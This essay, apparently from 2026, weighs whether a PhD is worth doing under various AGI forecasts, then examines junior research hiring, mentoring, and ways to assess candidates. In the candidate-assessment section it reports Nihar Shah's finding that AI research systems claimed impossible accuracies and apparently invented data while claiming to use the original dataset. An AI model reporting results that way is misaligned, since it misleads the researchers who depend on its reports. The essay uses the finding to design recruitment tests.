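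DeepTech's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026) points out that Sohl-Dickstein never said directly whether young people should do a PhD. He comes closer to an answer in the slides for the 2025 version of his talk. He asks academics whether they would do something different if this were their last job, and advises, "If you stay, do something you can only do in academia."

He works for a company that expects very capable AI soon, but so far progress has been faster than he forecast. In August 2025 he extrapolated that in early 2027 a model would manage a full day's work half the time. Public models passed that mark on METR's benchmark about a year before his predicted date. He also expected the best few percent of researchers to be in extreme demand for a period, before demand "drops to almost nothing". If he is right, a beginner needs to become very good, and quickly, but these two aims favour different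 routes.

### What the forecasts measure

A student deciding on a PhD will find published dates for advanced AI from 2027 to 2050. They refer to different events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), the group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 as the central date for an automated coder, a system that develops software almost entirely by itself. METR then reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures puts the chance that AI research is fully automated in 2027 at slightly better than even. That includes coding, so his date for an automated coder can't be later than 2027. Someone who began a PhD in autumn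 2025 has already seen the group's dates move about four years later and then most of the way back.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo, thinks full automation is equally likely to come before or after 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel had planned a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed.

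The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a much later date. The experts' median forecast was 2050 for AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had two earlier dates on its question list in July 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Meaning of the date |
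|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, December 2025 | An automated coder | May 2031 | Central value of a model |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Fully automated AI research | 2027 | Slightly more likely than not |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Median |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050 | Median if it happens before 2100 |
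| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 | Pooled forecast |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | Pooled forecast |

Subtracting one date from another doesn't measure how much people disagree, because an automated coder could exist for years before AI can do every professional's job. The 2050 median also applies only if AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. They answered before METR published its report on Anthropic, and might give earlier dates now.

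In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks some people are overreacting to that report. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam thinks the benchmark trends behind the early dates are badly misleading.

None of these forecasts gives the date that matters most for a career, which is when one more human researcher stops being worth training. That could happen before full automation, if one person with agents does the work of ten and nobody needs the other nine, or well after it, if people still want humans to choose the questions. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put all researchers out of work (transcript in AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He also expects future jobs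 to be radically different.

### When a PhD overtakes a fellowship

An invented example shows how much depends on that unknown date. Suppose a one-year fellowship produces nothing itself but leads to a job in which the researcher produces 1 unit of research a year. A PhD student produces 0.4 units a year for five years, and 1.6 a year after graduating. If human researchers stay useful for H years from now, and H is more than five, the totals are

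fellowship: H − 1

PhD: 5 × 0.4 + 1.6 × (H − 5) = 1.6H − 6

After five years, the fellow has produced 4 units and the PhD student 2. The PhD graduate then closes the gap by 0.6 units a year and catches up after another 3.3 years. The graduate therefore produces more in total only if human researchers stay useful for more than about 8.3 years, or past early 2036 for someone starting in September 2027.

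| Change to the illustrative example | PhD ahead after |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.3 years |
| The PhD takes four years | 6.3 years |
| Students produce 0.7 units a year | 5.8 years |
| Only 60% of fellows find a research job, and the rest produce nothing | 5.4 years |
| The fellowship year itself produces 0.5 units | 9.2 years |
| PhD graduates produce 1.3 units a year | 11.7 years |

Shortening the PhD by one year brings the break-even point forward by two years, which is a good reason to consider a shorter programme. The break-even point also depends heavily on how much a PhD improves a researcher, and nobody has measured that for researchers who work with agents. An applicant who already has a good research job should assume a smaller benefit from a PhD than one who has never finished a project.

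If agents double everybody's output, the break-even point doesn't move, because both totals double. If they make everyone steadily more productive, later years count for more, and the PhD catches up sooner. Agents could also bring the break-even point forward by doing the implementation that used to fill the first years of a PhD, which would help students more than graduates.

### Leaving before the end

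Starting a PhD doesn't commit a student to five years, because they can quit. In the same example, a student who could move straight into a job producing 1 unit a year should stay only if human researchers will remain useful for more than twice the time left in the PhD. That means more than eight years for a student with four years left, and more than two for a student with one year left.

Sohl-Dickstein's student had about two years of the PhD left and expected AGI in three. If human research stops being useful when AGI arrives, three years is less than the four the rule requires for finishing the PhD, so the student should take a job now. But if the student would have to do a year's fellowship before getting the job, the threshold falls to 2.3 years, and the student should finish. Finishing the PhD may therefore have been sensible, but the planned postdoc and faculty applications were much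 harder to reconcile with a three-year forecast.

Being able to leave also makes starting a PhD less risky. If human researchers stay useful for only three years, a PhD student who stays produces 1.2 units, compared with the fellow's 2. A student who leaves for a job after two years produces 1.8, so leaving removes three-quarters of the shortfall.

In practice it will remove less than that. The student has to recognise that the end is near, and employers may stop hiring just when many students decide to leave. Students can improve their chances by joining a programme that awards a master's degree along the way, publishing from the first year and doing an internship before they need a job. It also helps to decide in advance what would make them leave, such as agents starting to produce papers in their area that their adviser would accept.

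### Planning for several dates

Zvi gives two tests for a plan in late 2026. The plan shouldn't depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and it should have a fallback if the crucial events take longer. A plan built around one date fails at least one of these tests.

Suppose an applicant sees a 40% chance that human researchers stay useful for three years, a 30% chance of eight years and a 30% chance of 25. The example then gives these outputs.

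| Human researchers stay useful for | Chance | Fellowship and job | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 years | 30% | 7 | 6.8 |
| 25 years | 30% | 24 | 34 |
| Average | | 10.1 | 12.7 |

The PhD is the better choice on average, even though it turns out worse in 70% of cases. When human research ends soon, choosing the PhD sacrifices little because nobody has time to produce much. If human research continues for 25 years, the PhD's small annual advantage adds up. An applicant who considered only the median of eight years of remaining human research would decide against the PhD.

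That average assumes that the PhD graduate stays 60% more productive for two decades. If the fellow catches up after ten years of work and research, the graduate's lead in the 25-year case shrinks from 10 units to 1, and the fellowship is very slightly ahead on average. People keep learning at work, so some catching up seems likely.

The table also counts each unit of research equally. Someone who works on AI safety may think research matters much more if very capable AI is only three years away. This would favor the fellowship only if research in the three-year case were worth more than nine times as much as research in the other cases. Some people in AI safety would accept a factor that large, but few people in other fields have a reason to.

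### The case for a PhD as paid time to learn

Comparing these options by output during training may be a mistake, because they also differ in how much practice they give at choosing research questions. A PhD is one of the few positions that pay a beginner, even if poorly, to choose questions and get some of them wrong. A company needs results, and a fellow with four months usually works on a project that the mentor chose. If each project takes three weeks, the fellow can learn whether five or six ideas work, but may not learn whether any research direction was worth following. A PhD is long enough to learn that about a few directions.

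Narayanan told his ICML audience that people who expect AI to replace everything they do within a few years might sensibly try to build wealth quickly. He expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he thinks now is the best time to develop taste, judgement and skills that complement AI. He leads a university research team, so he has as much reason to value this kind of training as Sohl-Dickstein has to take early AGI seriously.

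DeepTech reports that when someone at Stanford asked whether research taste requires long exploration, Sohl-Dickstein said free exploration is valuable but tools might make it more efficient. It is plausible that tools would make testing ideas more efficient, but less plausible that they would do the same for finding out which results other people build on.

The case for a PhD also depends on whether the student actually gets the training. A student who spends five years implementing an adviser's ideas, with or without agents, gets little practice in choosing which ideas to pursue. Before accepting an offer, applicants can ask current students who picks their projects, how often they meet the adviser, how much they can spend on agents and compute, and what happened to people who left early. A fellowship with an excellent mentor followed by a job under a good senior researcher may teach more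 judgement than a PhD with an absent adviser. When an applicant has offers of different kinds, the supervisor is probably a better guide than the type of position.

### Which specialisms gain and lose

Fast implementation is losing value as a speciality, so someone who has always stood out by coding quickly will need to be good at something else as well. In June, Sohl-Dickstein said that he no longer writes code himself and rarely even reads it, although a year earlier he had still checked many details of the model's work. He thinks students still need some programming experience and have to understand what the code does, and he compares the change to the move from punch cards to Python.

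Evaluation design is becoming more valuable, because agents can improve almost anything that has a trustworthy score. It also has problems that nobody knows how to solve. When an audience member at Stanford asked how to test an AI's research taste, Sohl-Dickstein said it would be hard, because people might respond to a good score by deciding that the test hadn't measured taste. Writing another set of questions with known answers is less promising, because agents can already build harder versions of existing tests. Sohl-Dickstein also considers the behaviour of large groups of agents under-researched.

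Work on infrastructure, the systems that run experiments, will probably split in two. Routine support is shrinking because agents now fix the broken jobs that used to bring researchers to OpenAI's office hours. But an organisation that runs thousands of agents has to divide scarce compute among them, limit what they can access and keep test data hidden from them. Mistakes in this second kind of work can be expensive or dangerous, which gives employers a reason to keep people responsible for it, though it may not take many.

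Theory is also splitting, into finding proofs and inventing concepts. Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, finds that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. A newsletter report can't replace a check by mathematicians, but finding proofs is a risky speciality for a student even if this proof turns out to be wrong. Inventing the right concept is safer, because it can take decades to find out whether a concept was useful, and no agent can train on a score that arrives so late. The same delay makes it hard for young theorists to show employers evidence of their talent.

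Research that relies on physical experiments is somewhat protected from automation, since agents can't yet handle most laboratory equipment. Sohl-Dickstein would be surprised if robots still couldn't do physical experiments for people in 10 to 15 years, and they may be able to sooner. Even Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Sohl-Dickstein adds that better theories could reduce the number of experiments needed. Laboratory skill still looks more likely than fast coding to stay useful for the 8.3 years in the example, especially for a student who can also decide which experiments agents should propose.

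## Hiring, judging and training junior researchers

Every route into research depends on a laboratory, university or funder offering the beginner a place. Agents now do much of the work that used to justify that offer, and they have made it harder to tell from an application who would be good at the job.

### Whether junior posts are shrinking

Early in 2026, the journal *Nature* interviewed more than four dozen researchers who use AI in their work. In the resulting article, *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk*, many said laboratories already need fewer people to write code or do basic data analysis, tasks that often fall to graduate students and postdocs. Hannah Wayment-Steele, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said she would have found a research programmer very useful five years ago but now sees no need for one. Nanshu Lu, an engineer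 at the University of Texas at Austin, said laboratories there had become much more cautious about taking on graduate assistants and postdocs. She blamed both AI and uncertain funding, according to the Cypriot newspaper *Politis*.

These are the impressions of people who already use AI, and nobody counted positions. Lu's two causes are also hard to separate. Tenure-track jobs in psychology and related fields fell about as sharply in 2025 as in 2020, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Agents are unlikely to have caused the 2025 drop, since no university was replacing professors with them that year.

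*Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader but older picture of how researchers use AI, based on a survey of 457 software-engineering researchers between June and September 2025. Many respondents felt pressure to use AI, but they used it mainly for writing and the early stages of a project, and still did most of the methodological and analytical work themselves. If that was typical, agents had little chance to replace junior analysts before late 2025. The survey asked researchers about their own habits, so it can't show whether they hired fewer people.

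The best employment data cover the whole American economy. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records to compare people aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI with their peers in other jobs. By June 2026, employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The gap had been 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and most of the gap among young workers came from employers hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals.

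The 19% is the relative gap between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Since November 2022, employment of young people has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, or a gap of 19%, so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. Research requires both, since a newcomer can learn the standard training code from documentation but needs practice and mentoring to learn when to distrust its output.

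### Remote work as another explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think it is too early to blame AI for reduced junior hiring. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that jobs AI can do also tend to be jobs people can do from home (a correlation of 0.7). A study that measures only exposure to AI will therefore attribute some of the effect of remote work to AI. Remote work could reduce junior hiring by making juniors more costly to train.

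The timing supports this explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the junior share of new hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it.

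Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They add that young workers in exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. But they do not claim to have measured what AI caused, and they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data.

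Remote work probably explains much of how the decline began, but it explains less well why the gap was still widening in mid-2026. Deming's argument is compatible with both causes. He thinks remote work split junior jobs into separate, written-down tasks, which made them easier to automate later.

Other figures are less alarming. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies, including ones by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD, that found no distinct fall in junior hiring, or no rise in unemployment, after language models arrived. In the United States, 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Employers surveyed in autumn planned to cut hiring from that year's graduating class by 2.4%, but by spring they planned to increase it by 5.6%. However, 42% of recent graduates were underemployed. A graduate who wanted a research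 job but works in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment figures can look normal while the jobs that train people are disappearing.

### How little of this concerns AI research

None of these datasets separates AI researchers from everyone else, and AI research may be an exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. A fast-growing field can give more of each project to agents and still hire more juniors. But the 24% rise came before agents could write most of the code.

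There seems to be no public count of junior posts at AI laboratories or safety organisations over time. Anthropic and MATS still run their fellowships, which suggests that some demand for beginners remains. But Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that technology firms are paying extremely high salaries to a few stars while betting that AI will replace many entry-level and even mid-level engineers, though it doesn't count the firms' staff.

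A funder could easily collect this information by asking each organisation how many people it hired with less than two years of research experience, how many applied, and who supervises them. Until somebody does that, claims that junior jobs in AI research have collapsed, or that they are safe, are mostly extrapolated from other occupations.

### Who pays for training

A laboratory pays to train a junior researcher, but other laboratories share the benefit if the junior later moves to one of them. In an invented example, a junior's first year costs $80,000 in pay and supervision and produces work worth $60,000, so the net cost of training is $20,000. Over the following years, the trained junior's work is worth $100,000 more to employers than the junior's salary. If there is a 40% chance that the junior stays, the laboratory can expect $40,000 of that, for an average gain of $20,000 after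 the cost of training.

Now suppose an agent can do the same first-year work for $10,000. The junior's work then saves the laboratory only $10,000, so the net cost of training rises to $70,000. The laboratory loses an average of $30,000 on each junior it trains, although employers as a whole still gain $30,000. A laboratory that considers only its own budget will stop hiring juniors, unless it receives a subsidy of a little over $30,000 for each one.

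This calculation assumes the junior does the same work as before. A junior who can direct agents well may produce more than $60,000 worth of research in the first year, in which case training still pays for itself. That is more likely on problems with an automatic score than on open-ended questions, because the score corrects some of a beginner's mistakes.

South Korean technology companies may be an example of every employer hiring only experienced engineers and leaving others to train them. They used to recruit new software engineers in large groups, but *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that the leading companies now hire experienced people when they need them. IT job postings fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of them were for entry-level jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom may have contributed to the decline as much as AI, according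 to the paper.

Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made the same argument about science to *Nature*. He said that a laboratory that replaces its junior researchers with AI may get more research per dollar for a while, but the result will be a collapsing pipeline of new researchers and long-term decline.

Universities have somewhat different incentives, because they exist partly to train people who will leave. But a professor whose next grant depends on this year's results has much the same reason as a company to choose the agent over a junior researcher. A funder is better placed to pay for training, since it benefits from good researchers wherever they work.

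### Learning from the best people

Wilke worries about how many juniors laboratories train, while the economist Enrique Ide is concerned with who trains them. In his model, presented in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), automation can slow progress even if every novice still has a job.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and much of what they know is tacit, so a novice can learn it only by working beside them. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. An expert who leads a project needs several novices for the routine work that machines can't do. The least skilled experts don't lead projects, because they would lose money by hiring novices.

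Suppose there are 1,200 experts and 1,200 novices, and each project needs one expert and four novices. The best 300 experts lead projects, so every novice learns from an expert in the top quarter. An agent then takes over the work of one novice per project. The best 300 experts now need only 900 novices, and the other 300 novices go to the next-best 100 experts, who did not lead projects before. There are now 400 projects instead of 300, so output rises immediately. But a quarter of the next generation of experts will have learned from weaker mentors, and will pass on what they learned.

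How much this matters depends on how rare excellent experts are. Ide assumes a distribution with a fat tail, meaning that a few experts are far better than the rest. In a simplified version, a share 1/x^α of experts have at least x times the skill of the weakest. If each active expert trains n novices, skill grows in every generation by a factor of

g = n^(1/α)

When α is 2, each generation is twice as skilled as the last with four novices per expert, but only 1.73 times as skilled with three. The table shows total output, assuming that each project's output equals its leader's skill. It also includes a case in which the agent lets each expert run one and a half projects.

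| Total output | Before the agent: 4 novices per expert | After: 3 novices per expert | After, with 1.5 projects each: 4.5 novices per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's experts | 1,200 | 1,386 | 1,697 |
| Next generation | 2,400 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| The generation after | 4,800 | 4,157 | 7,637 |

In the middle column, the agent raises output by 15% at first. The gain disappears after one generation, and after two, output is 13% lower than it would have been without the agent. In the last column, the effect reverses because agents save the best experts enough time to lead more projects, and more novices learn from them.

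Novices in the model would pay for a place with one of the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't repossess what they have learned. They can only offer their labour, and their pay can't fall below zero. Automation makes that labour less valuable just when access to a good mentor matters more. The experts don't count the novices' future earnings when they decide how many to take, so they take too few.

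The important number for a research group is how many juniors each good mentor trains, which is the number of projects the mentor runs multiplied by the number of juniors on each. A mentor with three projects and two juniors on each trains six people. If agents reduce the need to one junior per project, that mentor has to run more than six projects to train more than six people.

Scientists do seem to have more projects they want to run. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research, and they reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google sells AI tools and the scientists estimated their own savings, so the seven-hour figure may be too high.

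But the same scientists reported that AI's output needs a lot of checking, which takes up mentors' attention. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 software developers in which merged code changes rose 98% and review time rose 91%. If research projects need as much extra checking, mentors won't be able to run many more of them. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the middle column better than the last one, and says this may be because today's automation saves experts too little time or because their attention has a hard limit.

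Ide has little evidence for his central claim, that novices end up with weaker mentors. He mentions anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. In his basic model, every routine task is an equally good chance to learn, but a junior loses very little when an agent takes over formatting plots. He relaxes this assumption in an extension. The slowdown also takes a generation to appear, so the damage will matter much less if AI can do the experts' part of the work before today's juniors become mentors. But a laboratory that counts on this and is wrong will have nobody to promote.

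### What a paper shows about its author

Published papers used to be a convenient way for laboratories to judge junior applicants. Even a mediocre paper took months of coding, debugging and analysis, so writing one showed some skill and persistence. Raffel says prospective students now send him drafts for which he would bet that a language model had the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the text, while the student "just prompted it along". He expected mediocre submissions to overload machine-learning conferences within a year or two.

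Most applicants can now afford to have AI produce a paper. *What Does It Mean Now That AI Is Creating Academic Papers?* (Krammer, 2026) describes a live demonstration in February in which the Singapore start-up Analemma used its FARS system to produce 166 machine-learning papers in about 417 hours, at a cost of around $1,100 each. At that rate, an applicant with $3,300 could add three papers to a CV in under eight hours.

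Peer review doesn't reliably show whether those papers are any good. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes an AI system called Carl, whose developers submitted four papers, produced with varying amounts of human input, to an AI conference in 2025. Reviewers who didn't know who had written them accepted three. The specialists who rejected the agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had spent months working on the same questions, which few reviewers have done. Krammer adds that journal submissions have grown much faster than the number of qualified reviewers over the past decade.

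Suppose that one applicant in five would make a good researcher, and that before agents, 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others had written a decent paper. Half of the applicants with a paper were therefore good, so a recruiter who considered only them raised the odds of picking a good one from 20% to 50%. If agents raise the shares with a paper to 90% and 70%, only 24% of the applicants with a paper are good, which is hardly better than choosing at random. The percentages are invented, but a paper loses value as evidence because agents make it easier for everyone to produce one and help the weaker applicants most.

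The Point's editorial *AI scientists are changing research institutions* says that nobody has worked out how to account for AI-inflated output in hiring and promotion. Recruiters will probably rely more on recommendations from people they know. These can be better evidence than a mediocre paper, because a mentor has watched the applicant make decisions. But papers also gave students at unknown universities a way to get noticed, and recruiters who give up on papers without a replacement will mostly hire the students of people they know.

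### Other ways to judge a candidate

Recruiters can test candidates directly. Agents became good enough to make this necessary only about a year ago, so nobody has followed candidates long enough to know which test is best for identifying strong researchers. The times below are estimates.

| Test | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Staff time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Whether the candidate understands a method without help | Rewards speed at work that agents will do | 30 minutes |
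| Oral defence of past work | Whether the candidate understands the choices in it | Favours confident speakers | 1.5 hours, with two examiners |
| Critique of a flawed result | Whether the candidate would catch an agent's mistake | Candidates may share the answer | 10 minutes |
| Paid trial project with agents | How the candidate chooses, checks and gives up on ideas | Takes days, which many people can't spare | 4 hours |

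Weak candidates are hard to spot without an unaided test, since nearly everyone who had an agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment produced good code. The test should be short and cover something the job depends on. For example, a candidate could write sparse attention for 16 words on a whiteboard and say what would happen if one line changed. A long programming test would measure how fast candidates write code, which matters less than it used to.

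In an oral defence, examiners should ask about decisions rather than results. A candidate who did the work can usually say which experiment they nearly ran instead, what surprised them, and which result they trust least. Someone who only prompted an agent can memorise a summary, but will struggle with the fourth or fifth follow-up question. Examiners shouldn't penalise a candidate for admitting that the agent chose the dataset, as long as the candidate can explain whether it was a good choice.

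Recruiters can base the flawed-result test on real failures. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave two AI research systems data with deliberate errors. One system reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the errors made impossible. Both systems sometimes seem to have invented data and then reported using the original dataset. A recruiter can reverse one answer in ten in a test set, tell the candidate so, and show them a report that claims 98% accuracy. A careful candidate will notice that even a perfect method should score only about 90%, and will ask to see the data. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who had used AI did worst at finding errors, so the test covers a skill that juniors may now lack.

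Recruiters who ask candidates to find a flaw in a report should first give the report to an agent. If the agent finds the flaw from a one-line request, a candidate working at home can use an agent to find it too. Recruiters can then use a harder flaw or watch the candidate work.

A trial project is the closest of these tests to the job. Every candidate gets the same question, the same budget for agents and three days' pay, and submits the logs with the result. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code of AI-produced research, and a recruiter can do the same on a small scale. The logs will be far too long to read in full, so the candidate can name the three decisions that mattered most, and the recruiter can read the parts around those. Someone who abandoned a weak idea on the first day for a good reason may be a better hire than someone whose agent happened to get a high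 score.

Of these tests, only the trial project measures whether a candidate picks good experiments, and it covers only one experiment. A group could add a prediction test. The group would describe ten experiments it has run but not published, give two possible outcomes for each, and ask the candidate to predict the results and explain why. Someone who guesses will get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time. If 60 applicants all guessed, about three would score that high, so the explanations matter more than the score.

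A small group can't give every test to every applicant. With 60 applicants, it could mark 60 critiques in ten hours, hold twelve oral defences in 18 hours of staff time, and review four trial projects in 16 hours. The total is 44 hours, a little over one working week. At $400 a day, the trials would cost $4,800 in pay. This is cheap compared with a year's salary for a bad hire, but a lot to spend on a summer intern, for whom the critique and one conversation are probably enough.

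### Paying for apprenticeships

The most direct remedy for too little training is for a funder to pay for it. New postdocs on the US National Institutes of Health pay scale earn at least $61,008 a year, according to The Transmitter. At that rate, which is far below what AI companies pay, a two-year apprenticeship costs about $122,000 in salary, before overheads and the mentor's time.

Ide's model supports a subsidy, because novices can't pay for good mentors themselves and the benefits outlast the job. It also suggests that a grant does more good if it places an apprentice with an excellent mentor than if it gives a weak group an extra worker. But the laboratory might take the money and neglect the training, as has happened with the postdoc. That position is supposed to prepare people to run their own groups, but many people now see it as cheap long-term labour, and only about 26% of academic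 postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs. To reduce this risk, an apprenticeship grant could pay separately for some of the mentor's hours and require that the apprentice choose at least one project.

Nobody has shown that such programmes make participants better researchers than they would have become anyway. Fellowship organisers cite their alumni's achievements, but they select people who were already likely to do well. A funder with 200 suitable applicants and 100 places could test the effect by awarding the places by lottery and comparing the two groups three years later. This would cost little beyond the follow-up, since the funder has to turn away half the applicants anyway.

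### Protecting practice and mentors' time

Existing employers can also reserve time for juniors to work without agents. Half a day a week is 10% of working time, or about $6,100 a year in salary for someone on the postdoc minimum. The randomised programming experiments partly support this, but none tested a weekly practice session. A manager with a deadline will be tempted to cancel the session, so it is safer to use it for work the group needs anyway, such as replicating an agent's main result.

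Having mentors run more projects doesn't raise salary costs, and it is the change that reverses the result in Ide's model. If a mentor really saves seven hours a week and each junior needs three, the saved time would cover two more juniors. But a mentor could also spend that time doing more research, working alone with agents. A department that wants the time to go to juniors has to ask for it, for example by counting trainees in promotion decisions. It should also start with one extra junior per mentor and check whether supervision gets worse.

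A group that can't afford more mentors might also get more from the ones it has by having juniors work in the same building as them a few days a week. This restricts the group to people who can live nearby.

### A profession for teaching research

In *The Research Guide*, Samsonau and Pearce (2026) propose that teaching people to do research should be a profession of its own. Research has science teachers and PhD advisers but nobody in between, whereas music has band directors, who train serious amateurs at a level between school music classes and conservatories. A research guide would show learners how an expert approaches an open problem, help them do it themselves, and gradually step back.

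If a guide costs $90,000 a year and works with 15 learners, the cost is $6,000 a year per learner. This is much less than an apprenticeship, though learners would need to support themselves. The case for guides rests on a comparison with sport and music and on a few famous schools, including the Soviet boarding schools for physics and mathematics. The proposal doesn't report a trial. It leaves the PhD as it is, and guides would work with school students, undergraduates and adults outside universities.

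A guide could plausibly teach a beginner to write a testable prediction, find the bug in a training script and read a result sceptically. It is less likely to teach them which questions in AI are worth two years of work, because teaching that requires an active researcher. Laboratories could use guides for the first few months and save their best researchers' time for people who have the basics.

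Samsonau and Pearce use the example of research software engineers, who had no name for their job until a workshop in Oxford in 2012. By 2024, the American association alone had thousands of members. But according to Zimo's *I znanstvenici osjećaju nelagodu zbog AI-ja*, Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, told *Nature* that research-programmer roles are now obsolete, which makes the example less encouraging. The need for a profession may change during the decade or more it takes to build, so a funder would do better to pay for a few guides now than to wait for certificates and a career ladder.

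### Compute instead of posts

A funder could also decide that agents are a better investment than people. Wen and colleagues' experiment cost $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, one postdoc's minimum pay would buy about 2,770 hours of agents working on a scored problem. The same money would buy 55 papers from a system like FARS, though there may be no demand for them.

The evidence for this is strong on problems with a trustworthy score, since agents in both of Anthropic's experiments produced better methods than the people they were compared with. It is weak on open-ended questions. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs had money left over, but they needed someone to stop them from dropping good ideas too early. A funder that buys only compute will eventually run short of people who can do that.

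Many university groups lack compute, and a junior who can't run experiments learns slowly, so funding is more useful when it covers both salaries and compute. A funder with $610,000 a year could pay ten juniors the postdoc minimum and leave them to find their own compute, or pay eight and give each about $15,000 for agents and processors. For most projects with small models, the eight would probably learn more.
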